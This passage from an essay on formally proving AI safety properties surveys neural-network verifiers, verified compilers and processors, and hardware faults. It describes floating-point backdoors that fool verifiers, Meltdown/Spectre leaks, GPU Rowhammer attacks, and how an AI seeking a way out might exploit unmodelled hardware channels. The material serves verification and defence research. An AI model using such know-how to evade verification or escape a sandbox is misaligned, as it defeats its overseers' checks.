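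The main track had 3,373 questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It uses linear bounds and splitting, as in the example, and runs them on graphics chips. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, settled 3,108. The overall rate depends heavily on which questions people submit, and the winner's results on particular sets are more informative:

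| Networks | Parameters | Property | Questions | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Suitable advice over ranges of flight states | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | Safe states lead only to safe states | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | Same class for reworded sentences | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 18 | 18 | 0 |
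| Medium image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after small pixel changes | 200 | 123 | 0 |

Difficulty depends on more than the network's size. Some of the VGG16 questions allowed a change to only one pixel. The vision transformers are tiny, but they use the attention mechanism found in language models, which is harder to bound, and the people who submitted them had removed the easy cases. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. This may be right, but the tools don't have to supply their proofs, and that set contains few if any counterexamples that could expose a wrong answer. The organisers penalised ACT on ten questions elsewhere. They hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, the trusted base includes the whole verifier rather than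 just a small kernel.

The control tasks come closest to the spending limit, because the property is an invariant that must hold throughout a bounded space of states. But the whole state consists of only two to six numbers, and the theorem relies on a model of the controlled system. The sentence filters come closest to language. They are meant to recognise, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the theorem covers only the small network that takes those numbers as input.

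Verifiers can't yet handle full language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about $10^{47}$ texts of ten tokens. A verifier that can only query the model would, in the worst case, have to try them all (*From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, 2026). Inspecting the model's internals helps, but not yet enough. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) proved bounds for individual layers of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but they write that verifiers don't yet scale to the full model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certified statements about attention in GPT-2's first two layers. In the second layer, for very small changes to the input, its method certified 47.9% of the queries of one type, compared with 0.2% for a standard method. This version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, fewer than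 VGG16.

Faster verifiers wouldn't be enough for Friendliness anyway, because nobody knows how to describe it as a region of output numbers.

### When the deployed network computes something else

Most of these proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. In the 32-bit format, $2^{24}+1$ rounds back to $2^{24}$, so computing $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ from left to right gives 0, while the 64-bit format gives 1. The order also matters, since $2^{24}-2^{24}+1$ gives 1 in both formats. When a computer adds a long list of numbers in parallel, the order can depend on the chip, the software library and how many inputs it processes together.

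In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used sums like the ones above to hide backdoors in a network that reads handwritten digits. They added a neuron whose weights form such a sum. The result depends on how the computer does its arithmetic, and under the chosen conditions it makes the network switch to wrong answers. One version had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, sensitive to the order of addition, had 0.11% accuracy on a graphics chip when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

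They then gave the altered networks to verifiers in ten configurations, including earlier relatives of the 2026 winner. All ten missed the precision-dependent backdoor. Of the order-dependent backdoors, all ten caught the easiest, four caught the next, and none caught the hardest, though that one never triggered in any of the eight environments tested. Most of these verifiers correctly bound the outputs of the ideal network, which differs from the one people run. If the firm's approval network had such a backdoor, a verifier could prove that the network refuses every overspend even though the copy on the firm's server approved them.

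Earlier attacks exploited rounding in other ways. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that someone who can alter a network's weights or architecture can make the verifier CROWN give wrong results. In 2021 Zombori and colleagues exploited the verifier's own numerical errors. The 2025 attack works even if the verifier makes no numerical error.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, attacked a verifier that was formally proved correct and calculates with exact fractions. Against normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only for changes of at most about two millionths, far too small to matter. At the usual size of change, a search found none for the test images. Murray then added a million to the value of every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit-reading network and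 cancelled the addition at the output. This makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding these huge values loses the small digits that determine the answer. The network still had 98.33% accuracy, and the verifier certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found an image within the certified distance that the network classifies differently. The same modification invalidated 2.5% of the certificates for a network that classifies clothing and 7.9% for one that classifies small photographs.

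To repair this, Murray bounds how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the region, and issues a certificate only if the network's answer has a large enough lead over the alternatives to withstand rounding as well as changes to the input. The repaired method rejects every certificate for which Murray had found a counterexample, and it takes milliseconds per image. The proof assistant Rocq has checked the theory, but the program that applies it is ordinary unverified Python and handles only simple, fully connected networks. Szász and colleagues suggest instead fixing the exact order of operations and having the verifier follow it. *TAO* (2025) describes systems that enforce such consistency, but doing so noticeably slows them down and adds engineering work.

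Rounding therefore looks manageable for a network that nobody has tampered with. If an earlier AI trained the network or edited its weights, the builders can't rule out tampering, so they need a proof about the arithmetic the machine will actually do.

### Proving only a small part

As with a gatekeeper, the firm can enforce its limit without verifying the network, because the theorem `within_limit` covers every list of inputs, including any that a trillion-parameter network might produce.

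A small component can enforce a spending limit because two numbers determine whether a purchase breaks it, and the code can read both. No such numbers determine whether an action is good for humanity, so the component would need the whole definition of Friendliness and a good enough model of the world to apply it, and it would no longer be small. A small verified network could evaluate actions instead, like the sentence filters, but it would depend on an unverified language model for its description of the situation.

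This approach can work for spending limits, access rules and perhaps an off switch. These safeguards are worth having even on an AI whose goals nobody can verify, but they don't make it Friendly.

### Replacing the network with code

Tegmark proposed letting networks discover algorithms, writing those algorithms out as code, and deploying the verified code instead of the networks. The two-neuron network shows why this is attractive. Anyone who studies it can see that the first neuron performs the useful computation, write the test `u + c ≤ 10`, and discard the network. The new code rejects the 100-dollar purchase that the network wrongly approved. Nobody has to prove that the code matches the network, and in this case matching it would reproduce the error.

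That depends on having a specification to judge the code by. For a task such as recognising a pedestrian, the network may be the best description anyone has, so people would want to know how closely the code follows it. One set of questions in the 2026 competition tests this on a small scale. Its proposers used a collection of linear formulas, each with a margin of error, to approximate a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. They asked whether the network's output ever falls outside the margin. α,β-CROWN proved that it does not in 59 of the 60 questions and found a counterexample in the other. But the network had only four inputs, two describing the aircraft's position and heading and two standing in for everything that might vary in the camera image.

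Nobody has extracted a verified program that does most of what a large language model does, and it isn't clear that a program people could understand exists. Even if one does, the builders could make it Friendly only if someone could define Friendliness. That definition is still missing, as it was for the hand-designed code of 2005.

### Proofs that follow the network's mechanism

The remaining route keeps the network and uses an explanation of how it works to shorten the proof. Gross and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) on one-layer transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. With four numbers, each from 0 to 63, one way to prove that the network is accurate is to run it on all 16.8 million combinations. But if researchers find that the network attends most to the largest number and copies whatever it attends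 to, they can check both claims on the weights, largely by comparing the 4,096 pairs of numbers.

A researcher turns an explanation of the network into a program that reads the weights and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A good explanation makes the calculation short and the guaranteed minimum high. If the explanation is wrong, the guarantee is still true but too low to be useful. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), researchers can therefore use the method to grade explanations for accuracy and simplicity. Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) have developed the method further.

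The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. No explanation fits the weights exactly, and the small differences have no usable pattern. In a real run they may mostly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for the case where they all push towards the wrong answer, and this allowance grows from one part of the network to the next. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for estimates of typical behaviour, but this would give up the guarantee that a proof provides. Their networks also lacked the layers that do much of the computation in ordinary language models.

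Of the three routes, this is the only one that could in principle show that a trained network *tries* to be Friendly, because it examines the network's internal workings. Researchers would have to find where the network forms its beliefs, which of them concern people, and how it chooses an action, then prove that these parts work as described on every input. Current methods for reading a network's internal activity are not dependable enough for this. They often use a second network to translate the activity into labelled features. In an example from Ladner and Althoff, the strongest features for a sentence about growing a pathogen suggest "cultivating a pathogen", but after some words are replaced with synonyms, they suggest "workplace culture". Ladner and Althoff also trained a translator for one GPT-2 layer that stays provably much closer to the original activity, but even then only two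 or three of its 20 strongest features were certain to survive such changes. Part of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the one-word substitutions.

Finding a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and the laboratories with the most experience have moved away from seeking one. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed for this full understanding. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

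Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire is more hopeful. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in October 2026 he estimated, from a sample of 500, that about 70% have one main meaning. His preliminary figure for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, is roughly 90%, although *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on his essay, cautions that this figure isn't comparable with the 1.7%. If he is right, explanations should become much easier to find. But a proof would still have to bound what the other neurons do, and a neuron's main meaning doesn't limit its effects. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind made a similar objection, that a neuron that recognises pointed objects could also play a part in a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks.

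## Stating the hardware assumption and proving parts of it

In early 2026 Kim Morrison, who works for the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. Claude also proved the main theorem about the new library, lean-zip, which is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) reproduces the theorem. Claude chose the size limit because it was enough to complete the proof, and slides that Lean (2026) published in June replace the limit with a parameter.

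kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, had another Claude agent attack lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs and watching for crashes. kirancodes first removed the theorems and documentation, in case an agent that knew about the proof gave up early. In 105,823,818 runs over about 19 hours, the agent found no memory errors in the library's own Lean code. It did find two other bugs, and a file of 156 bytes was enough to trigger either one.

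One bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. It reads a size from the file and requests that much memory, so the program crashes if the listed size is several exabytes. The other was in Lean's runtime. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserves $n+24$, but it keeps the sum in 64 bits, which wrap around to zero after $2^{64}-1$. If the size listed in a file is $2^{64}-1$, the sum comes out as 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and may read far more data into that space, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. Every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026 had this bug, and a fix was awaiting approval when kirancodes described the bug.

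The theorem about lean-zip is still true, because it concerns data that the library itself compressed, and the malicious files never went through the compressor.

The purchasing agent could fail in the same way as the runtime. Lean's whole numbers have no upper limit. Suppose someone rewrites the agent in a language that stores whole numbers in eight bits, so that 255 plus 1 is 0, and lets it accept proposals of any size. If 9 units are already used, a proposal for 250 units gives a sum of 259, which wraps around to 3. Since 3 is less than 10, the agent approves a payment of 25,000 dollars.

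### The layers under a proved program

When the agent evaluates `u + c ≤ 10`, a compiler has already translated that line into machine instructions, and the runtime has found memory for the numbers. The processor carries out the instructions. Its instruction set lists the instructions it accepts and describes what each one does. Engineers design a circuit to match that description, and a factory makes the chip. A proof about the line of code relies on all of this:

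| Layer | What the proof assumes | Has a proof replaced the assumption? |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The theorem covers every part of the program that matters | Yes, for some small systems |
| Compiler | The machine code does what the source code describes | Yes, for seL4 and for programs written in CakeML |
| Runtime | Memory management, input and output work as described | Yes, for CakeML programs on one simple processor |
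| Instruction set | The circuit carries out each instruction as specified | Yes, for several simple processors |
| Circuit design | The formal model of the circuit is right, and the factory's tools translate the design faithfully | Only in part |
| Manufactured chip | The physical device behaves like the circuit | No |

A proof about one layer replaces the assumption about that layer with an assumption about the layer below. Mathematics cannot completely describe any layer below the chip, so engineers have to test and measure the chip itself. In *Ecosystem for Trustworthy IT*, Lüth, Hutter and colleagues (2023) surveyed ten years of research for Germany's cybersecurity agency and concluded that proof methods for the layers above the chip had matured.

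### What seL4's proof assumes

seL4 has the best-documented set of assumptions. It is an operating-system kernel, the part of the system with unlimited access to the hardware (and unrelated to the kernel of a proof checker). Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that its C code does only what an abstract specification allows. They did this in two steps, first showing that a detailed design follows the specification and then that the C code follows the design.

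The proof took 20 person-years, about nine of which went into general tools and libraries. Klein and colleagues expected proving a similar kernel correct to take only six. Testing and student projects found 16 defects in the C code before verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144.

Most of the work went into more than 150 invariants, which every kernel operation has to preserve. A late change to how programs reply to messages affected less than 5% of the code, but it broke several invariants and took about a person-year to re-verify. This is one reason to think Schneier (2009), in *Proving a Computer Program's Correctness*, was too optimistic in estimating that verifying a 50-million-line operating system would take 200,000 person-years. Schneier assumed that complexity wouldn't increase with size. Since then, AI has made proofs take far less work, at least for programs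 like lean-zip that have a clear specification and do one thing at a time.

The project publishes its assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The main ones are:

- About 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors, and a similar amount on others, are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code load the kernel properly and put it into a consistent starting state.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches and its tables of memory addresses correctly.
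- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and it stays within its operating conditions.
- No other device overwrites the kernel's memory.
- For the proof that secrets don't leak, the model includes every channel through which information can travel.

The assumption about boot code would matter for an AI too, because a theorem about its starting state applies only if the machine loads that state. The assumption about other devices would also matter, because the graphics chips that run neural networks can read and write memory directly.

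The 2009 proof also assumed that the compiler was correct. For some types of processor, an automatic tool now proves that the machine code matches the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

According to seL4's developers, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code in testing or use since 2009. They have found small defects in every category of unverified code and assumption, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. Other researchers found a similar pattern in CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof. They used about six years of processor time to generate test programs and found no errors in the verified optimisation passes, but they did find bugs in the unverified front end.

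There is also a gap above seL4's abstract specification. The specification is formal, but people who write programs for seL4 work from its reference manual, which is in English. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, points out that nobody had proved that the specification implies the behaviour the manual describes. If the purchasing agent waits for an approval message from another program, for example, a proof about the agent needs a precise statement of what will have changed when the wait ends. Sison's group has nearly finished proving that the specification implies such statements for a few of the kernel's operations.

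### Meltdown and Spectre

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws that let one program read another's secret data on most of the processors then in use. seL4 was vulnerable to both, although its theorems were correct and the processors followed their instruction sets.

Both flaws come from two ways of making a processor faster. Reading main memory is slow, so the processor keeps recently used data in a cache, which it can read about 100 times faster. It also predicts which instructions it will need next and starts running them early. If a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it fetched stays in the cache.

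Suppose the purchasing agent's bank password is in memory that a malicious program isn't allowed to read. The program tries to read the first byte and uses the result to choose one of 256 places in its own memory to read next. A processor with the Meltdown flaw does both reads before it has finished checking whether the first is allowed. It then refuses the first read and undoes it, but the chosen place is now in the cache. The program times a read of each of the 256 places, and the fastest one reveals the byte. It can repeat this for the rest of the password. In a Spectre attack, the malicious program makes the victim's own code do similar early reads, for instance by training the processor to guess wrongly.

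None of this violates the instruction set, which describes the result of each instruction but not how long it takes. Manufacturers have specified processors this way since IBM's System/360 in 1964, as *Why ‘Correct’ Computers Can Leak Your Information* explains. seL4's model also left out timing, so the proof that secrets don't leak covered only the channels in the model. The project acknowledges in its list of assumptions that this part of the model is incomplete.

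*Crisis*, by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, describes a patch against Meltdown that needed surprisingly little change to the formal model but slowed the kernel down. seL4 may, by luck, already have had some protection against one form of Spectre, because its C code contains no function pointers. The developers had avoided them to make the code easier to reason about. Programs running on seL4 could still attack each other, and their programmers had to add their own protections against another form of Spectre.

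Gernot Heiser, who led the group, had already identified the underlying problem in *For Safety's Sake* (2018), which argued that the instruction set is no longer an adequate contract between hardware and software. A journal accepted the paper two months before the flaws became public, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Meltdown-Spectre amplifies call for new hardware-software contract*. Heiser and a colleague then applied the argument to the flaws in *Insecure by design*, published in The Conversation.

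Timing also matters for safety. To prove that an AI stops within one second of someone pressing the off switch, the builders need an upper limit on how long each instruction can take. Arm used to publish these limits but stopped when it introduced processors that execute instructions out of order.

Heiser proposed a stricter contract. For each piece of hidden state that affects timing, the manufacturer would have to give the operating system a way either to divide it between programs or to clear it when switching programs. By 2026 his group had a processor that could do this, an open design based on the RISC-V instruction set. It has an instruction that clears the hidden state inside the processor core and then waits until a fixed time, because the time clearing takes could itself reveal information. According to Sison, the x86 and Arm processors the group had tested earlier couldn't clear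 all of this state.

The proof that seL4 prevents these leaks is still under way and will apply only to hardware that meets the new contract. Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection* describes a plan for another company to verify the clearing instruction in the hardware.

A theorem that an AI always tries to be Friendly might still hold if the hardware leaked data, because the AI could keep choosing well while another program read its memory. But if builders rely on a proof that an AI can't read certain data or send messages out of its sandbox, a channel missing from the hardware model could make the guarantee worthless. An AI looking for a way out might also discover channels that nobody has thought of.

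### Proofs that reach the circuit

In 1989, Computational Logic Inc., a company in Austin, Texas, connected proofs about several layers of a computer system: a processor design, an assembler, a compiler for a small language related to Pascal, and a simple 320-line operating-system kernel. The company's engineers proved each layer correct relative to the one below, so a program's proved behaviour carried over to the logic gates.

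However, nobody could manufacture that first processor. According to UT Austin's account of the project, the design was incompatible with commercial tools, partly because some gates each drove unrealistically many others. The proof treated gates as logical functions, so it couldn't reveal this problem. In 1991 two of the engineers described a new processor, the FM9001, in a language meant for real circuits and proved it correct. LSI Logic manufactured it, and Matthew Wilding wrote a verified program for it that plays the game Nim. Nobody tested the processor, the compiler or the program in the conventional way, and all three worked the first time.

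The company's languages were too simple for practical use, and the verified compilers couldn't run on the verified processor. In *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor* (2019), Lööw, Kumar and colleagues overcame both limits. They built a simple 32-bit processor called Silver and used it to run programs written in CakeML, a practical language whose compiler has a correctness proof. These programs included the CakeML compiler itself.

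Their central theorem about the processor compares two descriptions of it. One is the instruction set, which changes the processor's state one instruction at a time. The other is the circuit, written in the standard hardware language Verilog, which changes state with each tick of a clock and may need many ticks for one instruction. If both start in matching states, then

$$\forall n\;\exists m:\;\text{circuit after } m \text{ ticks}\;\approx\;\text{instruction set after } n \text{ instructions},$$

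where $\approx$ means that memory, registers and everything else a program can see are the same. Lööw and colleagues joined this to the compiler's correctness theorem and to proofs about the code that handles input and output.

The combined theorem for a word-counting program applies if the memory initially contains the right code and data, the input is no larger than about 5 megabytes, and the devices around the processor behave as modelled. Under these conditions, the circuit eventually halts after printing either the correct count or, if it runs out of memory, only an initial part of the output.

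The comparison doesn't cover what happens between matching moments. Lööw and colleagues needed an extra proof that nothing visible changes after the program has halted. A spending limit might require proving more than that, because one stray payment signal between two instructions could break it.

Replacing assumptions with proofs also exposed mistakes in the assumptions. The compiler's main theorem had set inconsistent alignment requirements for certain memory addresses. No machine could meet them, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The fix was easy, but the researchers made it only after trying to prove that a real design met the requirements. When they first ran programs on Silver, the programs stopped at once because the memory layout was slightly wrong. The compiler reported any failed startup check as running out of memory, which the theorem allowed.

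Lööw and colleagues still assume, without proof, that their formal model of Verilog is accurate and that a commercial tool correctly turns the Verilog into a configuration for an FPGA, a chip that users can rewire after manufacture. They also trust the chip, the memory, and a second processor running Linux that loads the program. Making the system provable also made it slow. Compiling a one-line program took two to three seconds on an ordinary Intel processor and about four hours on Silver.

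In *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021) did something similar for a lightbulb switched on and off over a network. They verified the application, device drivers, compiler and a RISC-V processor in one proof assistant, Coq (now Rocq). According to an earlier talk at PLDI (2020), each verified part could also work with its ordinary counterpart, so the team could test the parts separately in a normal system.

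The lightbulb is closer to the purchasing agent than a word counter is, because it runs indefinitely and acts on the world in response to messages that anyone might send. Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to a server that uses modern cryptography. The theorem in *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* relates the machine code to the network packets the server receives and sends, and to the mathematics of elliptic curves.

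So someone could probably prove `within_limit` down to the circuit today. The agent needs only a few additions and comparisons for each purchase, so a processor as slow as Silver would easily be fast enough.

### What commercial chip makers verify

The processors in ordinary computers are much more complicated, and their makers took up formal proof after an expensive mistake. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician, found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 should give about 1.33382, but the Pentium gave 1.33374. Intel traced the error to five missing entries in a table that the processor used to guess the next digits of a quotient. Most divisions didn't use those entries, so Intel's tests had missed the problem. At first Intel offered replacements only to customers who could show a need, but after a public outcry it offered them to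 everyone and set aside 475 million dollars.

According to Moore's *A Mechanized Program Verifier* (2005), Intel's competitor AMD had the division algorithm of its K5 processor proved correct in 1995, before manufacturing the chip. Intel also invested in formal methods and later employed specialists to verify its floating-point arithmetic.

Moore also describes how engineers check that a formal model matches the design they intend to build. They run both on the same inputs, millions of times, and compare the results. This can't prove that the model is right, but it makes an error like the inconsistent condition in CakeML's theorem easier to catch.

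These proofs cover parts of a chip, but a complete modern chip also has firewalls between its components, special security modes and many devices with access to memory. *Sockeye* (2025) notes that the manuals run to thousands of pages of informal text, and presents a language in which engineers can describe such a chip formally and then look for security holes. Someone still has to translate the manual correctly, and the manual itself may be wrong. Heiser mentions processors whose cache-clearing instruction left some caches uncleared, contrary to the manual.

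Large AI systems do most of their arithmetic on accelerators, mainly graphics chips, and much less is public about these. Nvidia has published a formal model of the order in which memory changes made by one part of a parallel program may become visible to other parts. Researchers have also modelled how the matrix units round numbers, partly by feeding them test inputs, and have specified some smaller research accelerators. But nobody seems to have published a proof that the circuit of a commercial accelerator implements its whole instruction set, as Lööw and colleagues did for Silver. Manufacturers use formal tools on parts of their designs but rarely release the results.

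A theorem that accounts for rounding in a trained network has to cover every rounding method and order of addition the chip might use, unless the manufacturer specifies them. That may be too many possibilities for the theorem to be useful.

For a spending limit, the builders can avoid the problem by running the check on a separate, simple processor. Then it doesn't matter whether the accelerator calculates correctly, as long as it can't write to the checker's memory or reach the bank by another route. Verifying the simple processor and its isolation is a much smaller task than verifying the accelerator.

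### Whether a proof can be about a machine

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that program verification confuses abstract machines with physical computers. He accepted that people can prove theorems about programs for an abstract machine, which by definition follows its rules. But a physical computer follows causal laws, and only observation can show whether it behaves like the abstract machine. Fetzer concluded that no proof can guarantee what a program will do when someone runs it.

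Fetzer's article angered many computer scientists, who replied that nobody had claimed mathematical certainty about physical objects. Engineers calculate the load on a bridge from a model of steel, and the calculation is valuable even though it can't prove that the actual steel has no cracks.

But people outside the field did sometimes make such claims. British defence researchers had designed a processor called VIPER for uses where a failure could kill someone, and its promoters advertised it as proved correct. Avra Cohn, who had done much of the proof, objected in a 1989 paper, *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*. She had related an abstract specification of VIPER to a more detailed one, which was still well above the level of gates. More generally, she wrote that a proof can only relate one description to another. It therefore can't cover the chip itself or its designers' intentions,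 since neither is a description. In 1991 a company that had licensed VIPER sued the Ministry of Defence for overstating what had been proved, but the company went into liquidation before the case came to trial. Lööw and colleagues conclude from this that anyone who calls a processor verified must specify what they have proved and down to which level.

Fetzer and Cohn were right that a proof can't guarantee how a physical machine will behave, and seL4's developers make the same point in their list of assumptions. But Fetzer's argument is much weaker as a reason to doubt that proofs are useful. The untested FM9001 worked the first time, and seL4's defects have turned up outside what the proof covers. Fetzer said that claims about physical machines require this kind of evidence, and here it favours verification.

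For an AI, the dispute mainly affects how to word the theorem. Let $H$ be the hardware assumption and $S$ the safety property. The builders can prove that $H$ implies $S$, and they have to support the claim that their machine satisfies $H$ with tests and measurements. If the rest of the trusted base holds, then

$$\Pr(S\text{ fails})\;\le\;\Pr(H\text{ fails}).$$

If engineers estimate a one-in-10,000 chance that the purchasing agent's machine will depart from $H$ while in use, the chance of overspending is at most one in 10,000. The proof can't lower this number, but it lets the engineers concentrate on the hardware instead of unusual sequences of purchases.

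Yudkowsky's condition, that the transistors behave as they should, is too vague to serve as $H$. None of these proofs goes down to transistors, so $H$ should specify the level where the proof stops, such as a particular version of an instruction set or a circuit in Verilog. It should also specify the initial contents of memory and every device that can change them. If $S$ involves secrets or deadlines, $H$ has to cover timing. The Spectre flaw, for example, leaks secrets through timing even though the processor's transistors behave as its designers intended. The builders should also prove that at least one design satisfies $H$, a check that would have caught the mistake in CakeML's theorem.

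Even a precise $H$ normally requires the machine to work correctly at every step. If a single bit of memory flips, $H$ is false and the theorem no longer applies, even if the program never reads that bit.

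## Allowing for hardware that fails or is attacked

Even a correctly designed chip makes errors. The builders can prove a property that holds despite certain errors, but they first need to know which errors chips make and how often.

### How often processors make mistakes

The most familiar cause is radiation, which can flip a bit in memory from 0 to 1 or back. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that radiation causes about 50,000 failures per billion hours in one kind of unprotected memory, or about one every two years. Error-correcting codes (ECC), which store extra bits so that the hardware can repair small errors, reduce this rate about a thousandfold.

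Dixit and colleagues at Facebook investigated processors that calculate wrongly without reporting an error. One of the company's databases had been losing files, and engineers traced the loss to a single core, one of the units on a processor that run programs independently. That core, numbered 59, always returned 0 instead of 156 for the whole-number part of $1.1^{53}$, although it got $1.1^{52}$ right. The software used the result as a file size, so it treated the file as empty and skipped it.

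Facebook tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of faulty processors. Google had a similar problem, and *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reports a few faulty, or "mercurial", cores per several thousand machines. One of Google's cores encrypted data that only the same core could decrypt (Slashdot, *How Reliable Are Modern CPUs?*).

If the purchasing agent ran on a core that returned 0 for $9+3$, it would approve the purchase and repeat the mistake whenever it added those numbers.

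### Silent errors in AI training

Engineers call such unreported errors silent data corruption. Training a large AI model uses thousands of graphics chips (GPUs) for weeks or months, so even rare errors occur regularly. Meta attributed six interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent data corruption, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites both figures.

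ByteDance has since published more detailed measurements. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of monitored training there. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have about one incident every eight days. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure, such as an output that wasn't a number. The researchers ran the manufacturer's diagnostic tests on eight faulty machines and caught two. Testing chips before installing them also misses faults that develop later. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of the 23 defective GPUs it studied at the same company first showed errors about a year after installation.

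Memory faults cause more interruptions than silent corruption does, but they are usually easy to notice. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 unexpected interruptions of a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. GPU memory caused 155 of them. Another 37 involved numerical errors or silent corruption, which engineers traced to seven servers, sometimes after days of work. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

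Most silent errors do much less damage. Ma and colleagues trained the same models on healthy machines and on 15 faulty ones. The training loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts its data) stayed similar, but the weights diverged. In some later fine-tuning runs the loss spiked, and in a few cases this ruined the model. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) injected faults into small language models and found that repeating the latest training step after a suspicious update largely prevented the harm.

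Corruption during training doesn't invalidate a proof about the finished network, because verifiers work with whatever weights training produced. Corruption after the proof does invalidate it, so just before switching the AI on, the builders can compare a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights with one they recorded when they proved the theorem. This check can't detect a processor core that miscalculates while the AI is running.

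A compiler can cause errors that look much like those of a faulty chip. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces one bug to the compiler for Google's TPUs, a type of AI accelerator. To write text, Claude calculates a probability for each possible next token and picks among the most likely ones. The code used a fast approximate method to find the most likely tokens, but for some model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests, the compiled version returned completely wrong results. Sometimes it dropped the most probable token.

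An earlier workaround for a rounding problem had hidden this bug until engineers removed the workaround. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The engineers eventually switched to an exact method. A proof about how the source code chooses tokens would have remained valid throughout, even though the deployed system was choosing them differently.

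### Bit flips that an attacker causes

Some memory chips have a weakness called Rowhammer. A program that repeatedly reads certain parts of memory can flip bits in neighbouring parts that it has no permission to change. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to do this on a separate graphics card, in *GPUHammer*. In a demonstration on a shared GPU, they cut the accuracy of another user's neural network from 80% to 0.1% by flipping a single bit.

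Turning on ECC reduced this risk but could slow AI workloads by up to 10%. In September 2026, however, *GPUThor* described an attack that causes at least 500 times as many bit flips. Some of these change several bits at once, which the standard code can't correct, and they let the attacker gain extra privileges on a GPU even with ECC on.

### A theorem that allows for a flipped bit

Yudkowsky anticipated part of this problem in a parenthesis in his 2005 post. He wanted the builders to allow for some probability of error in both the transistors and the chip's specification, to test for such errors, and to require that a single flipped bit not destroy the system.

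The network that Lin and colleagues attacked fails this requirement, and so does the purchasing agent. Suppose the agent stores $u$, the amount used, in four bits. After it has spent 9 units, $u$ is stored as 1001. If the first bit flips, the stored value becomes 0001, which is 1, and the agent can spend another 9 units, for a total of 18 units, or 1,800 dollars.

The statement $u\le 10$ is still true, because $u$ no longer records the firm's spending. A different flip, from 1001 to 1101, makes $u$ equal to 13, which violates the statement even though the agent has spent only 9. To allow for flips, the theorem therefore has to be about $p$, the amount the agent has actually paid. No fault can change $p$, because it appears in the mathematical model but not in the agent's memory.

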